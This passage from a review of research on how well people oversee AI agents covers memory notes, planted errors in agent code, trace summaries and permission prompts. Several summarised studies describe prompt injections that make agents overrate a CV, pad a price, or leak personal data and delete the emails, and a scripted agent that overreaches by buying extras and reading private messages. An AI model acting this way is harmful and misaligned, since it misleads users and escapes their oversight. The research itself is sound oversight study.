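Random guessing would give 50%, so forgetting alone doesn't explain the 37.7%. Once people had written a sentence about an idea from the chatbot, they usually mistook the idea for their own. They were only slightly less confident in these answers than in their answers about ideas they had produced alone, and they were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

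The test may exaggerate the problem, because participants saw the sentence without the original idea. Many said they had judged partly by writing style, and a sentence in a person's own style is a misleading clue to where the idea came from. In ordinary work, however, people often have only the finished text to judge from.

Zindulka and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. They estimated that people remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognised and guessed the rest, slightly favouring themselves as the source. Someone who remembered and guessed at those rates would get about 65% of the AI-assisted ideas right, because 43% of the guesses would be correct.

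The participants used a chatbot and chose what to take from it, so they were not delegating to an agent. But people who share work with an agent could easily make the same mistake. A user who rewords an email her agent drafted might later believe the offer in it was her idea, and see no reason to check whether she had meant to make it.

### What the agent has stored

Some agents keep notes on a user's preferences and rules and apply them in later sessions. A user who doesn't know what her agent has stored may be unable to predict what it will do next. In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) questioned 132 people about a coding agent's notes after they had used it to build two web applications. One group's agent stored notes automatically, and another group shared an editable text file with the agent. The third group used MemoSync, a system in which the agent proposed notes for approval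 and displayed the ones it was using.

After each session, people saw every stored note and rated from 1 to 5 how completely they believed the agent remembered it. The researchers compared these ratings with the system's records. Accuracy averaged 93.6% with MemoSync, 87.1% with automatic notes and 76.2% with the text file.

These figures are hard to interpret because the agent really had stored every note on the list. The right answer was always 5, so someone who gave every note a 5 without reading it would have scored 100%, although the study included attention checks to catch people who did this. The test also could not measure whether people believed the agent had stored something it had not. Zindulka's participants claimed a quarter of unfamiliar sentences as their own, so false recognition can be common.

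People also said whether each note applied to the current session, the whole project or all of their work. Here the right answer varied, so agreeing with everything would not help. MemoSync users scored 76.2% and people with automatic notes scored 70.5%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.116). MemoSync users scored significantly higher than people with the text file.

Zhang and colleagues also asked participants how closely the agent had followed each note. They had a model rate this from the finished code, after checking a sample of its ratings against human judgements. On a five-point scale, participants' ratings differed from the model's by an average of 0.19 points with MemoSync, 0.42 with automatic notes and 0.38 with the text file. The agent followed most notes closely in all three groups, so large errors were unlikely. The result still suggests that people judge an agent's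 behaviour more accurately when the interface links each rule to evidence of its use.

MemoSync users averaged 70 checks over four sessions, compared with 7 and 9 in the other groups, but did not report a higher workload. This is encouraging, though they were paid participants who were asked memory questions after every session, so by the second session they knew what the researchers would ask.

### Recall, recognition, explanation and lookup

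These experiments used different kinds of questions, and the same user could do well on one kind and badly on another. The table gives an example of each kind for the user whose agent moved her trip.

| Measure | Example | Why a good answer may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | "What did the agent do about the hotel?" | She may remember the action without understanding its consequences. |
| Recognition | "Did the agent cancel the hotel or change the booking?" | She may guess, or work it out from her own request. |
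| Explanation | "Why did you have to pay the hotel?" | She may repeat the agent's explanation or invent a plausible one. |
| Lookup | "Find the cancellation fee in the trace." | She may never have looked without the question. |

Half of Balepur and colleagues' questions are labeled "recall" but tested recognition, because the students chose from options. Choosing from options probably made agent users look better informed than writing their own answers would have. The spreadsheet participants came closest to free recall, because they had to decide for themselves what to mention.

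Outside a test, a user who recognises a fact only when she sees it may be able to confirm an entry in the trace, but cannot use that fact in a conversation or notice that it conflicts with her plans.

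## Experiments that plant errors and record who notices

Quiz questions can tip users off about what to look for. To avoid this, researchers can plant a fault, called a seeded error, in the agent's work and see whether the user corrects it. In the trip example, the agent could book a new hotel room for the wrong night. Aviation researchers have used scripted events similarly, for example by sending another aircraft into a pilot's path and recording whether the pilot responds.

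If the user corrects the wrong date in the booking, she has almost certainly noticed the error. A failure to correct it is harder to interpret. She may not have looked, may have misread the booking, or may have noticed the error and put off dealing with it. With specialised work such as code, she may lack the skill to recognise an error.

Skilled people also miss things they would easily recognise. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a paper about failing to see visible things while attending to something else, describes a simulated traffic stop with a gun in plain view on the dashboard. About 58% of police trainees and 33% of experienced officers failed to notice it. Experience seems to have helped, but they all knew what a gun looks like, so the misses were failures of attention.

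### Catching errors by rejecting everything

A participant who rejects all of an agent's work will catch every planted error, so researchers also need to include correct work and record how often participants reject it.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested whether 86 Python programmers could spot incorrect assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each paired with an assertion, and half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones.

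The programmers rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, but they leaned towards accepting both. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 either way.

Most of the assertions came with an explanatory comment in plain language, but overall these comments did not improve accuracy. Programmers who saw inaccurate or incomplete comments judged the assertions less accurately than those who saw exact ones, yet were more confident than when they saw no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99). An agent's summary is also a comment on its own work, so a poor one might similarly leave a user more confident and less likely to find a fault.

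### Code that passed its checks

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people, mostly intermediate Python programmers, complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious error that made the automated checks fail in two, and had a "silent defect" in the other two, which broke one of the task's requirements but still passed the checks. Participants could not submit their work until the checks passed, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

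The researchers measured oversight in three ways. "Perceived oversight" was how confident participants were in the result and how thoroughly they thought they had checked it. "Behavioural oversight" was what they did to check it, such as reading the code or running their own tests. "Effective oversight" was whether they fixed the silent defect.

One task was to calculate what each member of a business owed, using a list of approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. Participants passed this request to the agent, which wrote its code straight into the file. The code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and the checks did not reveal this.

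Suppose a participant checks the code by running the example in the task description, and gets the expected answer. She then tries an approved charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $15, and gets the correct total of $40. Neither test shows how the code handles refunds. If she had entered a $40 charge and a $40 refund, the program would have returned $40 instead of zero. She hands over the code, confident that it meets the requirements. One real participant described similar reasoning about the checks and test cases: "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

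Nine of the 12 people who had this silent defect fixed it. In another task, the agent's code was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but it also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00. Only one of 12 people fixed that defect. Average confidence was high on both tasks (4.50 and 4.08 out of 5). Because catch rates differed so much between faults, the overall rate depends as much on which faults the researchers chose as on the participants.

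The researchers also traced how far people got in the 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect.

| What the participant did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automated checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the fault | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults without a targeted test, for a total of 28, or 39%.

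Few of the people who missed the fault had skipped checking altogether. Far more had checked in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example, without considering what might be wrong with this particular code. In five attempts, people produced evidence of the fault but misread it.

In another four attempts, people recognised the fault but failed to fix it. The study counts these as failures of effective oversight, but a test of awareness should count them as successes. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Applebaum and colleagues, 2026) planted unsuitable single-line suggestions in a coding tool for students. It calls them "inconsistent" rather than incorrect, because a student could accept one and still reach working code by correcting it later. Scoring only the moment of acceptance would also be a mistake, because it would count that student as having missed the problem.

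In *Looks Fine to Me*, more skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed about 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Feeling sure and feeling thorough

Participants did the six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, one program was correct, one had a silent defect and one failed visibly. Participants saw their first-round results before starting the second. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). They were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, but their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results better.

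They had also learned to expect errors. One participant, who had failed a task without realising it, thought "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more carefully from then on. The first round therefore probably better reflects how an unsuspecting user behaves.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 attempts where the silent defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their first-round results did not noticeably change this. In the second round, confidence averaged 4.22 when participants had fixed the defect and 3.94 when they had not.

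Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. However, people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than people who gave themselves low ratings. The rating is therefore useful for comparing one person's tasks, but not for comparing different people.

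Participants gave these ratings after finishing each task, so finding a fault may have made them feel thorough. They also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Checking for longer probably helps people find faults, but fixing a fault and testing the repair also takes time. A fairer comparison would stop timing when someone first recognises the fault.

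Participants also wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart activity and breathing. Across all attempts, people who fixed the defect shifted their gaze less often. But among the 16 participants who fixed one defect and missed another, this difference disappeared on one measure of eye movement and reversed on another. None of the watch's measures reliably separated successes from misses, although averaging over a whole task could hide a brief reaction.

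Gaze predicted performance much better in de Winter and colleagues' dial-watching experiment, where the task was mostly looking. But a programmer can look straight at the code that handles refunds without considering whether it subtracts them.

### How long a failure keeps people alert

In interviews before the experiment, one person recalled that an AI system had cited a nonexistent article, which "snapped" them back into checking. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore looked at whether a visible failure helped people catch the next silent defect. Overall, it did not. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after.

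The order of the tasks may have mattered, however. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after the visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Perhaps a failure makes people more alert, and one success is enough to end that alertness.

The evidence for this is thin because only six people had a correct program in between. They fixed 9% of the defects, but if their alertness had worn off, they would be expected to fix about 39%, as people did before a visible failure. Chance or harder tasks probably account for some of the drop. The researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but only two of the six tasks appeared in both groups.

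The number of planted errors can change how people behave. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people made diagrams with an AI system that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and those who saw more errors used the system less. In *Looks Fine to Me*, four of the six programs were faulty, so participants had more reason for suspicion than someone whose agent usually gets things right, and their catch rates may be too high. But one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort, and people may check more carefully when a mistake would have consequences for them.

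### Real mistakes in long traces

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, used an agent's own mistakes. The team, mostly from Microsoft Research, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

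In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six runs the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where residents can get different prices, and only two participants noticed the assumption.

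Participants found the trace long and repetitive, but careless reading did not cause every missed error. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order, read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart, and believed it, but the cart contained only two. A quiz that used the log as its answer key would have marked this false belief correct.

People can also notice a mistake and decide to accept it. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and thought that was probably good enough. Researchers who record only whether a user corrects an error would count this participant as unaware of it.

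For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to supporting screenshots, and a specification. The specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum member would bring no guests. Participants then judged whether the answers from finished runs were correct.

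| Summary | Wrong answers judged accurately | Right answers judged accurately | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification seems to have helped, but each summary came with its own three tasks, so the specification may have had easier tasks. The differences are also small in absolute terms, since the percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements.

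People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price on a web page. A flowchart makes the plan easy to see, which may be why people caught the fewest errors with it.

### Faster checking and more misplaced confidence

The third study tested a new display that combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a mark showing whether the agent had met it, and clicking it took the user to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

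Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the ordinary one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new display did not help them catch more errors. The difference came from the right answers, of which they accepted all 24 with the new display and 22 with the ordinary one.

The display seemed to help people catch errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271 without it. But when they missed an error, they were more confident in their judgement with the display (4.82 on a seven-point scale) than without it (3.64).

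Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as Hedges' g, which allows comparisons between results measured in different units. It is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, then reduced slightly to correct for the small sample. For confidence in missed errors, the difference is 1.18 points and the typical spread is about 1.34 points, which gives about 0.88 before the correction and 0.85 after it.

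| Outcome with the new display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy overall | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 | An average user would do better than about 57% of people using the ordinary display. |
| Time to catch an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 | An average catch would be faster than about 74% of catches with the ordinary display. |
| Confidence when missing an error | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 | An average miss would come with more confidence than about 80% of misses with the ordinary display. |

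If there were no difference, each percentage in the last column would be 50%. The percentages are approximate because they assume that results follow a bell curve.

The confidence intervals are very wide. The new display could have made accuracy moderately worse or much better, and the gain in speed could be zero. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero and is based on 11 missed errors with each display. Some of those errors probably came from the same people, so the true uncertainty is likely larger. The study gives a reason to worry about false confidence but does not establish how much of it the display caused.

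Green ticks may explain the effect. The researchers put one next to a requirement whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, even if this was false. Like the poor comments on the assertions, the ticks may have made people more confident without making them more accurate. Participants could also use the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have evened out accuracy between the two displays. Few people would redo an everyday errand this way.

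### Agents that mislead their users

An agent can also produce a false result because somebody has tampered with it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether users notice this in *Are You Sure?*. They recruited 303 people online, most of them frequent AI users with a university degree, and gave each person three of nine simulated tasks. Every task contained an attack. In one, hidden text in a job applicant's CV led the agent to overrate the applicant. In another, a tampered description of a taxi service made the agent add $10 to a competitor's price. In a third, a malicious email made the agent send personal information to the attacker and then delete both messages.

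Li and colleagues did not tell participants in advance that the study was about deception. The questionnaire for each task asked whether participants had noticed "anything unusual or questionable" in the agent's output, with the options "yes", "no" and "unsure". Anyone who chose "yes" or "unsure" had to describe what they had seen. The researchers counted both answers as noticing.

| Warning that participants received | Noticed something |
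|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply from the agent | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted them when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Only 2.7% correctly identified the manipulation, a figure that seems to cover just the people who saw the opening notice. The result for the interrupting alert is perhaps the most striking, because three-quarters of the answers reported nothing unusual even though the alert warned people that something might be wrong just when they could have checked.

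Confidence again did not predict who noticed the attacks. Before the tasks, about three-quarters of participants felt very or extremely confident that they could spot problems in AI output. This group noticed 8.0% of the attacks, compared with 8.9% for less confident participants. Participants who reported trusting the agent's output less were more likely to notice attacks, but they rated their trust after seeing the output, so noticing an attack may have lowered their trust.

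Technical professionals noticed slightly less often than other participants (6.8% compared with 9.6% with the opening notice). Li and colleagues call this an "expert's paradox", but the gap is small enough to be due to chance. In *Looks Fine to Me*, more skilled programmers caught more faults. Python skill helps someone test a Python function but may not help much in noticing a padded taxi fare.

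The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the paper gives the sizes of the three warning groups as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. It also reports that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack, far more than the rates above would suggest. The 28% and the lower rates could both be correct if the lower rates are shares of all tasks and the 28% is the share of participants who noticed something in at least one task.

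Some attacks were also harder to see. The email agent deleted the evidence, so a user who missed that attack might not have been careless. In the terms Charles Billings discussed, the user's attainable awareness may have been low. Even so, among people who had seen only the opening notice, 9.3% of answers about this task reported something odd, slightly more than the average. Some people may have caught the attack as it happened, but others may have been reacting to something unrelated. Because every task included an attack, nobody can tell how often people would have reported something unusual when nothing was wrong.

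### "Anything unusual?" and a direct probe

Someone who answers "no" to a neutral question may still have seen something. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five psychology experiments that tested this with simple images and about 25,000 people.

In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared for a fifth of a second. The researchers asked whether people had noticed anything unusual, and 28.6% said no. They then told everyone about the line and asked which side it was on. Of those who had said no, 63.6% chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If the people who did not know guessed at random, about 27% of this group had some information about the line they had just denied noticing.

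Nartker and colleagues also asked the neutral question of people who had been shown no extra object. In their largest experiment, 7.2% of these people said they had noticed something, compared with 71% of those who had been shown one. The team concluded from the two rates that people are cautious about saying yes. A person may be unsure of what she saw, doubt that she could describe it, or worry that the researchers will think she was neglecting her task.

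All of these could have applied in *Are You Sure?*, where anyone who answered "yes" or "unsure" also had to write a description. People may also have seen the false output without finding it unusual. But a red line is easy to recognise, while noticing many of the agents' faults required comparing the output with another document or price, so it is less likely that many of those who said "no" had half-noticed the attack.

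A direct probe avoids this caution. To find out whether the user in the trip example noticed the hotel's cancellation fee, a researcher could first ask, "Did you notice anything unusual about what the agent did?" and then, "How much did the hotel charge for the cancellation?"

| Answer to the neutral question | Answer to the direct probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the fee | Correct amount | She noticed the fee and thought it worth mentioning. |
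| "No" | Correct amount | She knew about the fee but did not find it unusual, or was reluctant to mention it. |
| "No" | Doesn't know | She never learned the amount, or has forgotten it. |
| Mentions something else | Doesn't know | She was suspicious, but not because of the fee. |

The neutral question has to come first, because the direct one reveals that there was a charge. *Are You Sure?* gave participants a questionnaire for each of their three tasks. In the published example, about an agent that writes cover letters, participants answered the neutral question and then learned that one letter contained manipulated content. If the other questionnaires followed the same order, participants already knew about one attack when they reached the second neutral question, so only their first answer was unprompted.

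## Experiments on approving actions as they happen

Many agents ask the user to allow or refuse a consequential action before taking it. Researchers can easily record the answer, but users can give the same answer whether or not they understood the request.

### What "allow" can mean

Suppose the agent moving the trip interrupts the user's meeting to ask, "Cancel Tuesday's hotel? The hotel will charge $90." She taps "allow". The log entry is the same regardless of what she understood or wanted. She may have understood the request and wanted it because she no longer needs the room. She may have understood it but only tolerated it, because she would rather have asked the hotel to move the booking but didn't think $90 was worth leaving the meeting for. She may have misread it and thought $90 was the price of Wednesday's room. Or she may have tapped the button without reading anything.

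Researchers could check whether she had understood by asking a factual question straight afterwards, such as "What is the $90 for?" If she answers "Wednesday's room", she probably read the prompt but misunderstood it, while "What $90?" suggests that she did not read it. Neither answer would show whether she wanted the cancellation, so researchers would have to ask that separately.

People can be satisfied with an agent's work and still object that it acted without checking with them. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use the agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. In one task, it wrote and sent an email to a professor without showing a draft. The students rated the result fairly well for success (3.70 out of 5 on average), but all 20 raised the lack of a confirmation step. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written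 and still thought it should have paused for a review. An instruction given at the start may therefore not mean that the user approves of the final step.

Some prompts make it almost impossible for users to understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, 31 of which involved prompts that showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that script contains, so a user could read the whole command and still not know what she had allowed.

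### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied how 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a scripted day. The agent organized an inbox and calendar, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for these goals, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

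One group approved or refused all 18 actions. In another group, a language model had already approved eight actions and left each participant to decide on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing whether the agent should act automatically, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

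Standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they blocked less overreach. After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The difference from automated review was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. The rules also did not clearly save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

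The rule-writers chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically.

| Overreach action | Approved, every action prompted | Approved, automated review | Approved, standing rules* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
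| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

*Only among people whose rules made the agent ask.

Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's goals did not require it, even if a participant might have welcomed it. Most people let the agent call the airport, quite possibly because they understood the request and thought it sensible. Excluding that action, the overall approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%, so the airport call does not explain the difference between the groups.

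The last column leaves out people who chose "never", which makes the remaining rule-writers look more permissive. This cannot explain why more overreach went ahead under standing rules, because the difference remains when everyone in the group is counted. Standing rules let 60% of overreach actions run, compared with 40% when people decided on each action individually.

Yan stopped assigning people at random partway through and put all later recruits in the standing-rules group, which could have made the groups less comparable. The result was similar among the 94 people Yan had assigned at random, but only 16 of them wrote rules.

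### What Yan's participants may have known

The rule-writers took an average of nine seconds to answer each prompt, and people who approved every action took about eight. That is long enough to read a prompt like "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", so most people probably read at least some of the prompts. However, a mix of long pauses and instant taps could produce the same averages.

Some people approved actions they had earlier said they would never allow. Before the simulated day, everyone answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own. The rule-writers later received prompts for 56 overreach actions that matched a question they had answered "never", and they approved 24.

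Participants may have changed their minds when they saw a specific case, but the wording had also changed. In the early question about messages, they read that they "didn't ask it to touch" them, while the description during the day was simply "Read your private messages". Participants had to work out for themselves that this went beyond the day's goals. Anyone who missed this would have misunderstood the situation even after reading the prompt correctly.

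The questions at the end could not show which of these had happened. Participants rated five statements about whether the process was hard work, whether they were often unsure, felt in control and clearly understood what each decision allowed, and whether they would use such an interface. All three groups reported high control, and none of the ratings differed reliably between the rule-writers and the others. Participants then saw a list of the actions that had gone ahead and marked each as fine, unwanted or unsure. Their answers help establish what they wanted, but cannot show whether they already knew what had happened, because the list told them.

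A short quiz before that list would have added the missing information. Yan could have shown participants a mix of actions that went ahead, actions they had refused and actions the agent never proposed, and asked which ones had happened. The simulation had recorded everything, so the correct answers were already available. Yan could also have asked which actions the day's goals required.

If a participant who approved the lounge pass remembers the purchase and knows that it was not part of the task, she understood the purchase and either wanted or tolerated it. If she thinks the task included a lounge pass, she misunderstood her instructions. If she does not remember buying anything, she may not have read the prompt, or she may have forgotten it.

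This would help explain why the rule-writers approved so much. They may have read the prompts less carefully because they felt protected by their rules, or they may have understood the prompts as well as everyone else but been more willing to agree. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, since a clearer prompt would do little for someone who already understands it.

### Measuring comprehension along with approval

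Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured comprehension as well as approval, focusing on actions that look harmless on their own. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Malicious text in a supplier's note then leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called "report.csv" and ask for permission to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the permission prompt alone gives no sign that the user has forbidden sending this data.

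Eighty volunteers, in four groups of 20, each judged six harmful and six harmless requests. Each group saw a different kind of prompt.

| What the prompt contained | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% |
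| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% |

The last version described how the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor, without mentioning that this broke the user's instruction. People who saw it approved fewer harmful requests than people with the log, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 points could be due to chance (95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more). The difference in comprehension was also uncertain. The evidence that information helps is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of arranging it.

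People who saw the short description could not have known where the file's contents came from, because the prompt did not include that information. Their low comprehension score therefore does not mean they were careless. In Billings's terms, their attainable awareness was low.

Comprehension rose as harmful approvals fell, which suggests that many of those approvals came from misunderstanding. But Hossain and colleagues do not report comprehension and approval together for individual decisions. The comprehension percentages are consistent with one question per decision, which would mean 44 wrong answers with the best prompt, compared with 29 harmful approvals. All 29 could have come from people who misunderstood, or many could have come from people who understood and approved anyway. Cross-tabulating comprehension answers with approvals would help to settle this. Hossain and colleagues also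 do not describe the comprehension questions, so it is unclear whether a correct answer meant knowing what was in the file or only where it was going.

When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people wrongly approved 7 of 30 requests with each of the two kinds of prompt that included a full history. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

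### Meeting fewer problems or catching more of them

A user can have fewer bad outcomes without getting better at noticing problems. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent, with 48 participants in a live web environment. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how involved the person stayed. The study measured separately how often the agent did something problematic and how often people successfully intervened once the problem was visible.

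Strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered problematic actions than whether they corrected them. People encountered fewer problematic actions with strategies that used a plan, but their interventions did not improve as much.

Suppose an agent makes 40 serious mistakes in 100 runs and its users correct half, leaving 20. When users check a plan beforehand, the agent makes only 20 mistakes, and users again correct half, leaving 10. The plan has halved the harm, but users are just as likely as before to miss any particular mistake. A researcher who counted only the harm might conclude that users had become more alert.

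The comparison can also understate users' attention. If a plan prevents the obvious mistakes and leaves subtle ones, users who correct the same share of mistakes with a plan as without one may be paying closer attention. This is hard to rule out with a live agent, because its behavior varies between runs. Yan's script avoided the problem by giving everyone the same 18 actions, but it was less realistic than a live agent.

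As with planted errors, a failed intervention does not prove that the user missed the problem. But Chen and colleagues' qualitative findings suggest that recognizing the problem was part of the difficulty, because whether people intervened depended both on the controls they had and on whether a risky moment seemed to need their judgement. On a hotel's website, for example, the button that makes a cancellation final may look just like the five "continue" buttons before it. A researcher could pause the agent before that final click and ask the user what it will do.

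### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger test with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in an evaluation but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic used the result to support replacing most prompts with that check.

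The testers were working in an environment set up for the study, so some of the 86.4% who approved the command may have recognised the danger but not cared what happened to someone else's test files. Asking testers about the command immediately after they approved it could have identified these people. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so it is unclear how many of the 143 refusals came from people who were refusing a lot of commands.

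Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but some of the drop may have another cause, since testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and may have been less careful from the start. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which reviewers tire, so asking for more approvals improves safety up to a point and then reduces it. This result depends on an assumption about how people tire, which the paper did not test on people.

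A browser game allows a rough comparison with people who have been warned about threats. Players have 60 seconds to approve or refuse a coding agent's commands, some of which would destroy files or send passwords to a stranger. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the game's creator analysed more than 40,000 plays and found that the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The game also used different commands and different people, and about a third of the commands players saw were threats.

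The players chose to take part, many probably after seeing the game on the technology forum Hacker News, and some may have played several times. A few sent in fake scores, including one for reviewing 465 commands in a minute, according to scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*. The game therefore cannot show how often programmers catch threats at work. Comparisons between commands are more informative because players judged them all under the same time pressure.

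Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer. They approved "npm run analyze" 64.7% of the time. This command normally runs a harmless script, but the agent's history, just above the prompt, showed that the script would also send data to an outside server. Some players probably did not read the history, and others may have read it without understanding the code. The clock made both more likely, since stopping to read left less time to score points.

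Refusing commands was not a reliable sign of understanding either. About 35% of players caught every threat, though the average play included only three or four. Only 21% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players also refused a harmless command to clear out old build files 45% of the time.

Some commands had no agreed right answer. Players split almost evenly on one that displays the user's shell settings file, where some programmers keep passwords and others keep nothing sensitive. *Oversight Has a Capacity* found similar disagreement when reviewers judged which of 125 agent actions were risky. Their agreement score was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A researcher who marks approvals as right or wrong has to decide who is correct in such cases. Asking "What will this command display?" avoids that problem,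 because people who disagree about the risk can still agree on the answer.

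## Interviews, surveys and usage records

In the approval experiments, researchers chose what the agent would do and knew which actions users should refuse. Interviews, surveys and usage records cover agents that people use for their own work, often for months. This makes the evidence more realistic but harder to check, because researchers rarely have an independent account of what those agents did.

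### Claims of full understanding

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Larissa Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the survey respondents, 73.0% claimed full understanding of their agent's behaviour, 24.3% claimed partial understanding and one person claimed none. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. Most interviewees talked for 30 to 45 minutes, and someone who talks about an agent for that long will probably come across something they don't know. The survey respondents only ticked a box, so their higher figure doesn't show that they were overconfident.

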